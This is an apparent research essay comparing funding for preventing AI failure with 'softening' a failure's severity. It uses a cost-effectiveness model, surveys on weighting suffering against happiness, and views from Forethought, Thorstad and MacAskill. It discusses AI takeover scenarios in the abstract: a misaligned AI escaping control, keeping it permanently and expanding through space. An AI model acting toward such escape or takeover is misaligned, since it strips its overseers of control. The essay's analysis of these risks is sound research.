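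Forethought also argues that ignorance about a barely explored area justifies spending at least enough to find out how tractable it is. The running example supports this when the uncertainty is large. Suppose the funder who thinks b is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0 has 20 units to spend. Without further information, the best division is about 14 units for softening and 6 for prevention, which gives an expected D of 0.150. If a 2-unit study could reliably show which value was right, the funder could spend the other 18 units on the better option, and the expected D would be 0.139. The study is therefore worth its 2 units, even though it reduces neither P nor S. A real study would be less reliable, and it would be worth less if the funder already had a strong opinion.

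The comparison also depends on where funders draw the boundaries of a field. The Corrigibility Research Fund supports work on AI systems that accept correction, which is a form of prevention. According to Manifund, it gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round of 2026 and had paid out another $75,000 in prizes by the end of September. The total is about what the Center for Reducing Suffering expected to spend that year. Other funders support similar research, but a donor who treats all prevention as crowded could miss good projects. X and Y should measure effort on the particular problem, including close substitutes.

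Forethought guesses that improving the futures in which humanity survives is 10 to 100 times more neglected than helping humanity survive, and 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two factors roughly cancel. The same could be true of softening. But if softening is 270 times more neglected than prevention, it would have to be 270 times less tractable for the factors to cancel, which is outside the usual hundredfold range. A funder who still rejects softening must think that it is close to impossible, that nobody has a workable plan, or that the true gap in neglectedness is much smaller.

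### Money and AI labour still to come

Today's totals may matter less than the totals at the time AI failure would happen. If other funders will later pay for the same prevention work, a donor who pays for it now only brings it forward.

Prevention seems likely to attract much more money even without help from donors who focus on severity. Forethought points out that US government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, the country would be willing to pay over $1 trillion to remove a 0.1 percentage point risk of a catastrophe that would kill every American. Forethought does not expect spending on that scale, but it expects some of this latent demand to turn into spending as the dangers become more obvious. It sees no comparable demand for improving what happens after a takeover.

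Recent growth fits this expectation. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Only about one in six of the 2026 safety papers had an identifiable link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder. The expected tripling of grants in 2026 is weaker evidence because part of it is a forecast. For example, Manifund expects $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, but the foundation had not published a list of its AI resilience grants by November.

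If total effort on prevention rose from 100 units to 1,000 while softening stayed at 10, prevention's rate would fall to 0.1% and softening's lead would grow from threefold to thirtyfold. This assumes that a unit of work has the same effect whenever someone does it. Early prevention may do more if it trains the people who will lead later projects. Forethought acknowledges that latent demand can also make prevention more tractable. If one unit of work to inform the public about the risk led others to fund five units of prevention, it would cut P by about 5%, more than a unit of softening would cut S.

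AI systems may soon do much of the research. Forethought warns that problems arising late in a period of rapid AI progress will receive more AI labour, so early human work on them is more likely to become irrelevant. It considers discounting the value of such work by as much as 90% and argues that what remains can still be large. Softening's rate would fall from 3% to 0.3%, below prevention's 1%, if the discount applied only to softening, but softening would keep its lead if the discount applied equally to both kinds of work.

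The effect also depends on what people ask the AI systems to study. The table shows three ways AI labour might add to the totals in the running example.

| AI labour | X | Y | r_P | r_S | Better use of a unit now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 units for prevention only | 1,100 | 10 | 0.09% | 3% | Softening, 33 to 1 |
| Nine times past effort for each | 1,000 | 100 | 0.1% | 0.3% | Softening, 3 to 1 |
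| 1,000 units for each | 1,100 | 1,010 | 0.09% | 0.03% | Prevention, 3 to 1 |

In the last case, AI labour removes the neglect that softening's lead depends on, and only the difference in tractability remains. Companies seem more likely to use AI labour to keep control of their systems than to make a loss of control less harmful. If so, human work on softening keeps more of its value, and some of the most useful early work may be preparing questions about severity and persuading companies to assign AI labour to them.

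Some work on making AI failure less severe also cannot be postponed. For example, a backup goal has to be in the AI before it escapes control, so AI labour may be able to help for only a short time. Decisions about how a future civilisation treats digital minds could come later, with far more AI help. Forethought adds that new fields take years to mature and that work on neglected problems looks better if human-level AI is at least three years away. If it is closer than that, adding a specific safeguard to systems already in training is more likely to matter than building a new research field.

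## The value lost when AI fails

So far, the running example counts only suffering. By that measure, an AI that painlessly replaced humanity would do no harm, even though nobody would be left to enjoy the future. Most people who work on prevention care a great deal about that loss. Adding this loss to the model reverses the example's result unless suffering counts for far more than happiness.

### A formula with an upside

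The fuller model needs three more quantities. The upside, V, is the positive value of the future if AI does not fail, in the same units as S. The residual suffering, R, is the suffering expected in that same future. It includes the suffering of wildlife that settlers spread to other planets, and of the victims of an AI whose makers gave it cruel goals. The suffering weight, w, is the number of units of happiness needed to outweigh one unit of suffering. The expected value of the future is then

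U = (1 − P)(V − wR) − P × w × S

The first part covers futures in which AI does not fail, and the second covers failures.

A unit of prevention moves a probability of r_P × P from the second part to the first. With that probability, the world gains V − wR and avoids wS, so U rises by r_P × P × (V − wR + wS). A unit of softening raises U by r_S × P × wS. Dividing both gains by P × wS shows that prevention is the better use of the next unit when

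r_P × [1 + V/(wS) − R/S] > r_S

If V and R are both zero, the bracket equals 1 and the equal-percentage rule applies again. P still cancels, so the likelihood of failure doesn't affect the choice by itself. But S no longer cancels, so if failures turned out to be much worse than expected, the advice would shift towards softening, because the value of the good future would be small compared with the suffering in the bad one.

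In the running example, V is 100 from here on and R is 0 for now. The future without AI failure then contains 100 times as much happiness as an average failure contains suffering.

| Suffering weight (w) | Bracket | Gain from a unit of prevention | Gain from a unit of softening | Better use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 0.202 | 0.006 | Prevention, 34 to 1 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.22 | 0.06 | Prevention, 3.7 to 1 |
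| 50 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Equal |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 6.0 | Softening, 2.7 to 1 |

Prevention leads until w reaches 50. The term V/(wS) is the main formal reason prevention dominates on symmetric views, which weigh a unit of happiness and a unit of suffering equally. Softening can at best remove the suffering from a failed future, while prevention removes it and also saves the good future.

Softening could still be the better choice if it is extremely neglected. At w = 1, its rate must be 101 times prevention's. All AI safety grants together are 270 times the two charities' budgets. If past effort on prevention exceeds past effort on softening by the same ratio, softening is the better choice only if doubling the work on it would cut severity by at least 23%. If the true ratio is 27 to 1, the required cut is about 93%.

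The V of 100 is an assumption, like the rates. Softening becomes the better choice when V falls below 2w, so at w = 1, V would have to fall by 98%, from 100 to 2. There are several arguments that V is smaller than it looks, but they would change the choice only if they brought V below that threshold.

### How large the upside could be

A civilisation from Earth might reach about 10^22 stars. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use, V is enormous, but not everyone accepts this assumption. *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025) is a written debate among several philosophers and researchers about whether it is better to prevent extinction or to improve the futures in which humanity survives. MacAskill asked the others to imagine a large, happy and peaceful society that never leaves the solar system and lasts five billion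 years. On the proportional view, that society achieves less than one part in 10^22 of what is possible. The view also implies that a one in 10^22 chance of filling every star with such societies, with near-certain extinction otherwise, would be better than a guarantee of that one society.

MacAskill finds this conclusion wild and thinks common sense favours some ceiling on value, but also considers views with a ceiling deeply problematic and does not endorse any particular one. MacAskill and Assadi raised the possibility that the future's goodness has a ceiling but its badness has none. This is the important case for the model, because S could then approach or exceed V, even for someone who gives small amounts of happiness and suffering equal weight.

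Other catastrophes could also cut the future short. The philosopher David Thorstad explores this in *High risk, low reward*, starting from a simple model in which every century of human existence has the same value, v, and brings the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is

v × (1 − r) / r

If the risk is 0.1% per century, the expected value of the future is 999 centuries' worth, but at 20% it is only four. A risk that stays at 20% leaves very little future to save. This weakens the argument, often made by people who put this century's risk at about 20%, that prevention is overwhelmingly important because of the vast future at stake.

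In this model, cutting the current century's risk by a fraction f is worth f × v, whatever the initial risk. A 10% cut removes more probability of extinction when the risk is high, but the future it saves is proportionally shorter. Even removing this century's risk completely is worth no more than one extra century.

Suppose the V of 100 in the running example assumes a later risk of 0.1% per century. If the later risk were 1%, V would be about 10, and prevention would still be clearly better than softening at w = 1. If it were 20%, V would be 0.4 and softening would be better. The two options are equally good at a later risk of about 5% per century. This calculation leaves S unchanged, which is reasonable if an AI that had taken over would be safe from the disasters that threaten humanity.

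Even if each century is more valuable than the last, reducing risk now is worth much less if the risk stays high in later centuries. Thorstad considers a future in which the value of each century grows with the square of time, as it might if people settled more and more of space. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth about 50,000 times the value of the present century if the risk is 0.2% per century, but only 4.5 times if it is 20%.

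The better defence of a large V is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that humanity faces high risk for a while and then becomes much safer. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth less than half a century. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should work hard to survive until Monday. The second will almost certainly die within the year whatever they do, and would do better to make the remaining time pleasant.

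Thorstad doubts that the dangerous period will be short. Writers who expect wisdom or cooperation to end this period rarely explain how risk would fall by the required factor of hundreds or thousands. A world government, for example, would represent at most about 20 times as many people as a country that already has 5% of the world's population. Thorstad reckons this would make preventing extinction at most 20 times as important to the world government as it is to that country, well short of the required factor.

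But the paper sets aside the most important argument here, that advanced AI might end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under the control of a single system able to manage every other risk. The definition of AI failure used here already assumes that an AI could keep control permanently. That assumption gives some reason to think an AI with good goals could keep civilisation safe for just as long. The reasoning is weaker if humanity avoids AI failure by never building such a system, because the later risks would remain.

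Estimates of the benefits of prevention often leave out other dangers. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) reworks an earlier estimate of the cost of saving lives by reducing the risk of biological catastrophe. The original estimate was as low as 12.5 cents per year of life, on the assumption that humanity would otherwise survive for a million years. With a total extinction risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to $50. A funder who treats V as the value of a future free from all catastrophes makes the same mistake about AI, since preventing AI failure doesn't change the risks of pandemics and nuclear war.

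*Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* raises a related objection, that work against extinction mostly moves probability to futures only slightly better than extinction, such as one where the last human dies a year later. This seems less convincing for AI failure than for most disasters. A lasting takeover would change the long-term future, and avoiding it by giving the most powerful systems good goals could also have lasting effects.

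Even so, the future that prevention saves may be worse than average. In Forethought's example of a well-run and a badly run world, the first achieves 19% of the best feasible value if it survives and the second only 1%, for an average of 10%. Because nearly all catastrophes happen in the badly run world, a future saved by prevention achieves only 1.9% on average. In the running example, the same proportional reduction would lower V from 100 to 19. Prevention would still be better at w = 1, but softening would become better once w exceeded 9.5 instead of 50.

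Forethought also gives an argument in the other direction. If computers can be made far more efficient, AI takeover is more likely because progress is faster, but the future is also more valuable because each computer can do more. Forethought thinks the link between high risk and poor prospects is stronger, but calls the matter debatable.

### Whether others would use the resources

The loss would also be smaller if another civilisation made good use of the stars that humanity never reached. *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* draws on two earlier models of how often civilisations arise and how they spread. Its best estimate is that other civilisations would eventually take 84% of the resources that a spacefaring humanity would have used. A more conservative model gives 64%.

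These estimates depend on evidential decision theory, a disputed theory of rational choice under which people should consider what their choice indicates about the choices of others who reason exactly as they do. In a very large universe, humanity could have many exact copies. Counting their choices gives more weight to regions where civilisations are fairly common, because more of the copies would be there. According to the post, the claim is mostly incorrect under causal decision theory, which considers only what an action causes.

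If other civilisations recovered 84% of the resources and used them as well as humanity would, losing humanity's future would mean a loss of 16 units instead of 100. Softening would then be worth more than prevention once w exceeded 8. The post also mentions that another intelligent species could evolve on Earth and make up for the loss, since the planet may stay habitable for another one or two billion years. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, a participant in the symposium, doubts that evolution would produce a technological culture a second time.

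However, this argument applies to extinction much better than to AI failure. A pandemic that killed everyone would leave the stars free for other civilisations, whereas an AI that took over and expanded through space would use them itself. If it spread as far as humanity would have, other civilisations would get the same resources as if humanity had survived, and the loss from failure would still be the full 100 units. Forethought makes a similar point: an AI that covers the universe with worthless structures does active damage if it displaces aliens who would have used the resources well.

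The existence of aliens would therefore weaken the case for preventing pandemics far more than the case for preventing AI failure. It would also give people another way to make failure less severe, because a misaligned AI that did not try to expand would destroy humanity's future but leave most of the resources to aliens.

### Value in a future run by AI

A misaligned AI might also create something valuable. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, once guessed that this would recover about 25% of the value lost through failure, but said that further thought could change his estimate to zero or to more than 90%. He rejected the idea that people should welcome whatever their AI descendants choose to do. An AI could be more like an automated company pursuing profit across the galaxy than a child with its own tastes, and such a future would not necessarily be good.

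*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a later reply to Christiano, is more optimistic. It argues that many people dismiss these futures because they picture an AI that turns everything into paperclips, but that an AI with odd goals might still be conscious and find satisfaction in achieving them. Others expect these futures to have much less value. In the symposium, Greg Colbourn, a donor who campaigns for a global halt to advanced AI development, said that AI successors probably would not matter morally. David Manheim argued that AI would most likely lack feelings by default, partly because nobody knows how to create sentience.

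In the model, if a failed future still contains 25% of the upside, the value at stake in prevention falls from 100 to 75. Softening then beats prevention once w exceeds 37.5, or once it exceeds 5 if the share is 90%. For softening to beat prevention at w = 1, the AI's future would have to be more than 98% as good as humanity's, and anyone who believed that would be nearly indifferent about who controls the future.

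The same reasoning supports trying to add value to failed futures rather than only reducing the suffering in them. Raising the share from 0% to 1% would add 0.2 units to expected value, which is 1% of the upside times the 20% chance of failure. That is almost exactly the gain from a unit of prevention at w = 1, and over 30 times the gain from a unit of softening that only reduces suffering. Someone with symmetric views who wants to make failure less bad should therefore ask whether people could influence what a misaligned AI values or enjoys, as well as whether they could keep it from causing pain, though nobody has shown that either is possible.

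### Improving the futures that survive

A third option is to make the future better if AI does not fail. Will MacAskill and Phil Trammell's Surviving × Flourishing model for Forethought supports this. Its ratio of 36 to 1 in favour of closing the shortfall in Flourishing depends heavily on the inputs. The ratio falls to 1.9 if Surviving is 65% and Flourishing is 50%, and rises to 9,801 if they are 99% and 1%. Forethought leans towards a ratio of around 100.

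In the terms used here, this work raises V or lowers R and adds value only if AI does not fail, while softening lowers S and adds value only if AI fails. The table compares them at w = 1 and R = 0, with prevention always cutting P by 1% of its current value.

| Gain in expected value | P = 20% | P = 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention (P falls by 1% of itself) | 0.202 | 0.808 |
| Improving surviving futures (V rises by 1%) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
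| Softening (S falls by 3%) | 0.006 | 0.024 |

When failure is unlikely, a 1% improvement in the futures where AI doesn't fail does four times as much good as a 1% cut in the chance of failure, but it does less good than that cut when failure is likely. People who expect AI to fail therefore have a reason to prefer either preventing failure or making it less severe to improving those futures, although their pessimism doesn't help them choose between the first two.

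The boundary with softening is less clear in Forethought's own definitions. A future counts as a failure to survive only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, where 100% is the value of one of the best feasible futures. If a misaligned AI took over and produced a future worth 1%, humanity would have "survived", and work to raise that 1% would count as improving Flourishing. Forethought proposes some work of this kind. For example, developers could choose an AI's intended goals so that the future would still be good even if alignment failed and the AI disempowered humanity. Under the literal definition, a galaxy full of suffering minds also counts as survival, with a negative value. But the formula assumes that Flourishing is positive on average, so it is a poor guide for anyone who mainly fears such futures.

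It is unclear whether anyone can raise V by 1%. Forethought says that if the case for this work fails, it is probably because V is too hard to raise. Most people already want to avoid dying, so a campaign against extinction only has to convince them that the danger is real, while a campaign for AI welfare has to make them care about something new and may be opposed by those who profit from AI labour. There are also fewer technical fixes. One company or foundation can pay for alignment research or stockpile protective equipment, but rules about who owns distant star systems need agreement between governments. In the example with a 20% chance of failure, a unit of effort spent on raising V would have to increase it by about 0.25% to match a unit spent on prevention.

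Mogensen raised another doubt in the symposium. Extinction is permanent, but changes in values and institutions may fade, so the case for this work seems to depend on some event soon that would lock them in. MacAskill replied that such an event was quite a bit more likely this century than extinction, because advanced AI could enforce institutions indefinitely and settled star systems might be easy to defend. Mogensen's instinct was that extinction was at least as likely. A lock-in would preserve good and bad institutions alike, so R would last as long as V.

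### When survival brings more suffering

So far, R has been zero, which is unrealistic. A thriving civilisation would probably contain some suffering, and because it might create far more minds than an indifferent AI would, it could contain more suffering in total. In the running example, an R of 2 would mean twice the suffering of an average AI failure, but only one unit of suffering for every 50 units of happiness, which many people would call an excellent future.

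Without any upside, expected suffering is P × S + (1 − P) × R. When R is greater than S, lowering P makes the futures with more suffering more likely. If R is 2, a unit of prevention raises expected suffering by 0.002, whereas it lowered expected suffering by the same amount when R was zero.

Some people take this possibility seriously, as Gloor's institute did before 2016. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*, by a team that had entered a contest for critiques, concluded that human extinction may be the lesser evil given how bad the future could be. The team began with little background in the subject, and it thought that humans plausibly help animals overall by reducing the number of wild ones. Its conclusion doesn't transfer directly to AI failure. Extinction could leave a universe without suffering digital minds, but a misaligned AI might create them, so R has to exceed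 S, not just zero. The size of R also depends on whether people who kept control would notice the suffering and correct it.

Prevention makes the future worse overall only if the extra suffering outweighs the upside, that is, if w(R − S) > V. The table shows where this happens in the running example.

| Residual suffering (R) | Softening beats prevention when w is above | Prevention does net harm when w is above |
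|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | Never |
| 0.5 | 40 | Never |
| 1 | 33 | Never |
| 2 | 25 | 100 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 11 |

With an R of 2, someone who weights happiness and suffering equally still gains 0.198 from a unit of prevention, almost as much as before. The objection to prevention holds only for people who give the upside very little or no weight.

Those people need not conclude that they should let AI fail, because they can try to reduce R. With an R of 2 and a 20% chance of failure, a 1% cut in R lowers expected suffering by 0.016, nearly three times as much as a unit of softening. Reducing R would also appeal to people who want humanity to survive, while opposing prevention would not.

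## How much weight suffering gets against happiness

In the running example, softening becomes better than prevention once the suffering weight, w, passes 50. But two people who set w at 3 and 300 may have the same values, because w depends on which experiences they compare.

### What the weight compares

Happiness and suffering have no natural unit, so a weight between them means little unless it refers to two specific experiences. Althaus (2018), in *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, imagines a woman named Anna who would accept a minute of torture only for many years of a flourishing life, but would accept a week of depression for one hour of that life. If "many years" means ten, she gives suffering over 5 million times the weight of an equal duration of happiness in the first trade, and 1/168 of the weight in the second.

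A usable weight therefore compares, say, a day of torture with a day of ordinary joy, or the worst possible state with the best. The upside, V, must be in the same units. Suppose a day of the greatest possible bliss is worth 20 days of ordinary joy. Someone who would need 1,000 days of ordinary joy to make up for a day of torture would then need only 50 days of bliss. A future worth 100 units of bliss is also worth 2,000 units of joy, so V is twice w on either scale, and prevention and softening are equally good in the running example. Combining the w of 1,000 from the joy scale with the V of 100 from the bliss scale would wrongly make softening look 2.7 times as good as prevention.

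### Values and forecasts

Althaus distinguishes two ratios that people easily confuse. The N-ratio, or normative ratio, is how much more important it is to reduce bad things than to increase good ones. If the bad things are suffering and the good things are happiness, the N-ratio is w. The E-ratio, or expected ratio, is a forecast of how much good the future will contain for each unit of bad. The further a person's E-ratio exceeds their N-ratio, the better the future looks to them, and the more reason they have to prevent extinction. If their N-ratio is higher, they have more reason to reduce s-risks or improve the quality of the future.

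The running example has an expected 80 units of happiness and 0.2 units of suffering, an E-ratio of 400 to 1. The future is worth having on balance if w is below 400, but extra effort does more good in softening than in prevention once w passes 50. Someone with a weight of 200 should consider the future worth having and still put the next unit of effort into softening, where it would do twice as much good. The two ratios are not enough to make that choice, which also depends on what each kind of work achieves. Althaus likewise says that tractability and neglectedness have to be factored in.

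Separating the N-ratio from the E-ratio shows what kind of argument could change someone's mind. Evidence about the future might sway a funder who weighs happiness and suffering equally but expects a terrible future, though it probably wouldn't sway an optimistic funder with an N-ratio of 10,000 to 1. The separation isn't perfect, because whether someone forecasts a good future depends on what they count as good. Althaus imagines a utilitarian and an AI that wants many paperclips and few spam emails. They could agree on every fact about the future and still have E-ratios of 1,000 to 1 and 1 to 10.

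### Downside-focused and upside-focused views

Gloor calls a value system downside-focused if, in practice, it mainly recommends making bad futures less likely, and upside-focused if it mainly recommends making very good futures more likely. The classification therefore depends on facts as well as values. Classical utilitarianism, which gives happiness and suffering equal weight, is upside-focused if vast happiness is achievable, but would be downside-focused if the future were almost certain to be miserable.

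One critic objected that these categories group views that have little in common. Someone who gives suffering slightly more weight than happiness agrees with a classical utilitarian about nearly everything, but agrees much less with someone who cares only about suffering. Gloor replied that, for the long-term future, different views tend to recommend one of two broad sets of projects. In the running example, the recommendation switches at a single weight, but people with weights of 45 and 55 would both be close to indifferent.

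Gloor estimates that a view becomes downside-focused when it treats reducing extreme suffering as about 100 times, or perhaps 1,000 times, as important as creating the best happiness that technology could produce. This estimate is for a broader choice than the one between prevention and softening, so it doesn't have to match the example's break-even weight of 50. That figure comes from the formula with an upside. If R is zero, the break-even weight is

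w = V / [S × (k − 1)]

where k is softening's proportional rate divided by prevention's. The table keeps S at 1.

| Upside (V) | Softening's rate relative to prevention's (k) | Break-even weight |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 2 | 100 |
| 100 | 3 | 50 |
| 100 | 11 | 10 |
| 19 | 3 | 9.5 |
| 2,000 | 3 | 1,000 |

Plausible changes to V or k move the break-even weight across Gloor's whole range and well below it. Gloor thinks a near-ideal future is about 40 times less likely than one in which people or machines settle space but produce far less happiness. If many of those less happy futures involve no AI failure, V is lower, which lowers the break-even weight.

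### What surveys find

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) provides the most detailed evidence on the weights people use, from nine experiments with 5,776 participants. In one, some participants imagined a world of 1,000 people, each either extremely happy, with feelings like falling in love, or extremely unhappy, with feelings like being tortured. On average, they said that about 76% would have to be happy for the world to be better than no world at all. Others considered lives that mixed the two feelings and gave almost the same answer, 75%. Both figures imply that suffering gets about three times as much weight as happiness.

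Torture may be more intense than falling in love, so 278 people in another experiment were told that the happy and unhappy experiences were mild and equally intense. The average answer fell to about 61%, which gives suffering roughly 1.5 times the weight of happiness. The most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants chose 50% or 51%, which amounts to equal weights.

In a third experiment, 356 people used a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the best bliss imaginable), with very mild feelings at −1 and +1. The last column below shows the weight per point of suffering that each average answer would imply if participants had taken the scale literally.

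| Happy people | Unhappy people | Share who must be happy | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Extreme | 72% | 2.6 |
| Mild | Mild | 65% | 1.8 |
| Mild | Extreme | 82% | 0.05 |
| Extreme | Mild | 62% | 160 |

If suffering and happiness had equal weight, it would take 100 mildly happy people to make up for one person in extreme suffering, so more than 99% of people would have to be happy. Participants asked for only 82%. They adjusted for intensity in the right direction but by far too little, so their answers cannot establish a single weight.

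Wording also matters, and questions about taking action produce much higher numbers. When the researchers asked in a pilot how many times more happy people than unhappy people a world would need, the median answer was 8.5. In another pilot, cited in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, 172 people considered pushing a button to create a world with 10 suffering people and some number of happy ones. The median participant wanted 1,000 happy people, which gives suffering a weight of 100. The number may be higher because people think it is wrong to cause suffering, even when they accept that the resulting world would be good.

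| Question | Weight | Better use of a unit in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Mild feelings of equal intensity | 1.5 | Prevention, 23 to 1 |
| Falling in love against torture | 3 | Prevention, 11 to 1 |
| How many times more happy people | 8.5 | Prevention, 4.3 to 1 |
| Pushing a button to create a world | 100 | Softening, 1.5 to 1 |

Other surveys show concern about suffering without measuring its weight against happiness. The Center for Reducing Suffering cites a 2017 survey of 14,866 people in which about a third ranked "minimizing suffering" as the top aim for a future civilisation, making it the most popular choice. In a 2015 survey of 99 people, about 45% said that no number of extra happy years would persuade them to accept one minute of extreme suffering.

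Bruers (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, suggests that even the moderate asymmetry could come from the wording of the question. Caviola and colleagues asked when a world becomes "overall positive". If they had asked when it becomes "overall negative", people might have required a similar majority of unhappy people. That would mean people weigh happiness and suffering equally but are reluctant to call a mixed world either good or bad. Reinstein, who commissioned that review and another for the Unjournal, which evaluates published research, looked for follow-up studies and found none. The second reviewer added that an average of very different moral positions may not match anyone's actual view.

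These doubts also affect attempts to apply the survey's results. According to *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?*, applying the asymmetry to the life ratings in the World Happiness Report gives a negative total for the world's wellbeing. But a weight based on comparing torture with falling in love may not apply to ratings of ordinary lives.

How the weight on suffering changes with population size may matter more for AI failure than the weights themselves. Caviola and colleagues asked 789 people to choose between civilisations that differed only in size. Participants preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, but slightly preferred one billion to ten billion. When everyone was unhappy, they preferred the smaller civilisation at every size, and more strongly as the numbers grew. If people value additional happiness less at larger scales but don't discount suffering in the same way, they could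 give suffering much more weight relative to happiness for a galaxy of minds than for a village. However, some participants may have preferred the smaller happy civilisation only because they worried about overcrowding, despite instructions to ignore it.

### The case for equal weights

In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that giving suffering a weight above 1 relative to happiness is either meaningless or harmful, depending on what their common scale measures. If it measures moral importance, a unit of each matters equally by definition. If it measures contribution to a person's wellbeing, a higher weight conflicts with people's interests. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering for 10 units of happiness. With a weight of 10 on suffering, the trade counts as a loss of 40 units, even though it makes everyone better off.

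Benthamite, who makes short videos about ethics, proposes a physical unit instead. One unit of happiness would be the amount in the happiest brain that a given number of particles could form, and one unit of suffering would be the amount in the brain that suffers most, made from the same number of particles. A weight of 2 would then mean that one unit of suffering counts as much as two units of happiness, although nobody can yet measure either unit.

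The objection about people's own interests is harder to answer. One reply is that people may approve the trade in a different state from the one in which they suffer. An athlete in agony after an accident might wish never to have been born, then return to the sport months later and decide it was worth the risk. It's not obvious that the second judgement should override the first. The objection also has less force for AI failure, because the minds that suffer in a failed future are mostly not the people who would enjoy a good one.

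Another argument for equal weights is based on what people could build with future technology. In 2012, Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term future, argued that pleasure and pain are probably equally energy-efficient, since he saw no reason to expect a difference. As Knutsson (2017) explains the argument, a computer designed to produce as much pleasure as possible per joule would produce as many units of pleasure as a computer designed for pain would produce of pain.

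Human experience seems to contradict this, since the worst pain feels much stronger than the best pleasure. Evolution may explain why. Failing to escape a predator can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while missing a meal or a mate usually reduces them much less. Natural selection may also have acted more strongly against animals that could give themselves endless pleasure than against animals that could torture themselves, because few would choose to torture themselves. If so, the imbalance comes from how animals' brains evolved, and designed minds might not share it.

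Correcting for the bias in human experience could raise V relative to S, because a civilisation that cared about happiness might design minds to be happy, while an indifferent AI would cause suffering only as a by-product. If the correction made V ten times as large and left S unchanged, the break-even weight would rise from 50 to 500.

Knutsson, a philosopher who defends suffering-focused views, doubts that it makes sense to ask whether a joule of energy produces more pleasure or more pain. Nobody could answer that question for fear and pride without first defining units of each, and the same is true of pleasure and pain. Even if the totals were equal, pain could still reach a higher intensity, and a machine that produces pain could be easier to build. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* questions whether pleasure mirrors pain. On some Epicurean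 views, the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure, so there is no positive counterpart to torture. Equal energy requirements would not settle how much moral weight pleasure and pain should each get.

### The case for giving suffering more weight

Knutsson and Vinding, in an introduction to suffering-focused ethics, argue that relieving extreme suffering is urgent in a way that adding happiness isn't. Someone who is starving needs help now, but it isn't an emergency if a contented person could be happier. They also point out that failing to prevent torture leaves a victim, while nobody is harmed if a happy person is never created. Victims may also judge that nothing could make up for their suffering, or be too distressed to judge at all. Knutsson and Vinding think other people's happiness wouldn't justify overruling them.

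These arguments may concern how people should act more than how good an outcome is. In Ursula Le Guin's story about the city of Omelas, the city's happiness depends on the misery of one imprisoned child. Many readers sympathise with the citizens who leave, which might suggest that the happiness cannot outweigh the child's suffering. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) thinks readers are reacting to the wrong done to the child. Mogensen imagines a version in which the child lives in a distant country and the city's happiness doesn't depend on the suffering, but rescuing the child would destroy that happiness. In that version, Mogensen no longer feels that the happiness is too little to justify leaving the child there. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld considered a similar case and still felt that it was too little.

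If Mogensen is right, Omelas supports a rule against using people and gives little evidence about w. Such a rule would not favour either prevention or softening, because neither uses the victims of AI failure for anyone's benefit.

### Suffering that nothing outweighs

Some people reject any finite weight for suffering. Negative utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that leads to the least suffering, and Ord distinguishes several versions. In the absolute version, only suffering counts. In the lexical version, happiness counts only as a tie-breaker, so no amount of it outweighs even a pinprick. In the threshold version, happiness can outweigh mild suffering but not suffering beyond a certain point. The weak version gives suffering a finite weight above 1.

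These views differ little in the running example. As w grows without limit, softening's advantage approaches 3 to 1, only slightly more than at a weight of 1,000. Threshold views also change what S and R measure, because suffering below the threshold hardly counts. Under such a view, an AI failure that left trillions of minds slightly uncomfortable would matter far less than one that tortured a thousand.

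Ord objects to the absolute and lexical versions of negative utilitarianism by imagining a joyful utopia. Under the absolute version, it would not matter if the utopia's people lost nearly all their happiness and were left with background music and potatoes. The lexical version would require that loss if it spared one person a thorn prick.

The threshold version avoids both results, but Ord argues that it needs an implausible jump. His argument uses a series of pains from a pinprick to agony, each barely worse than the one before. If each of 1,000 steps makes the pain 1% worse, the agony is about 21,000 times as bad as the pinprick. That difference is finite, so if some happiness can outweigh the pinprick, enough happiness could outweigh the agony. To avoid this conclusion, a defender must say that one tiny step makes things infinitely worse, or deny that happiness can keep adding value.

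Mogensen shows that rejecting the threshold version also has a price. The argument starts from two claims that many people find plausible:

- Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
- However many good lives are added to a world, adding enough lives that are only just not worth living makes the whole addition bad.

The argument also assumes that any two populations can be ranked, that the rankings are consistent, and that people unaffected by a choice don't affect the ranking. Suppose one tortured life were no worse than some number of slightly bad lives. Then a hundred tortured lives would be no worse than a hundred times that number, and the same would hold for any number of tortured lives, which contradicts the first claim. So a single tortured life must be worse than any number of slightly bad ones. Since enough slightly bad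 lives outweigh any group of good lives, by the second claim, a single tortured life must also outweigh any group of good lives.

Mogensen doesn't endorse this conclusion, and Ord's series of pains gives a reason to reject the first claim. But rejecting it could mean accepting that a vast number of slightly bad lives would be worse than ten billion lives of constant agony. Someone could instead reject the second claim and hold that some lives are good enough to justify any number of slightly bad ones.

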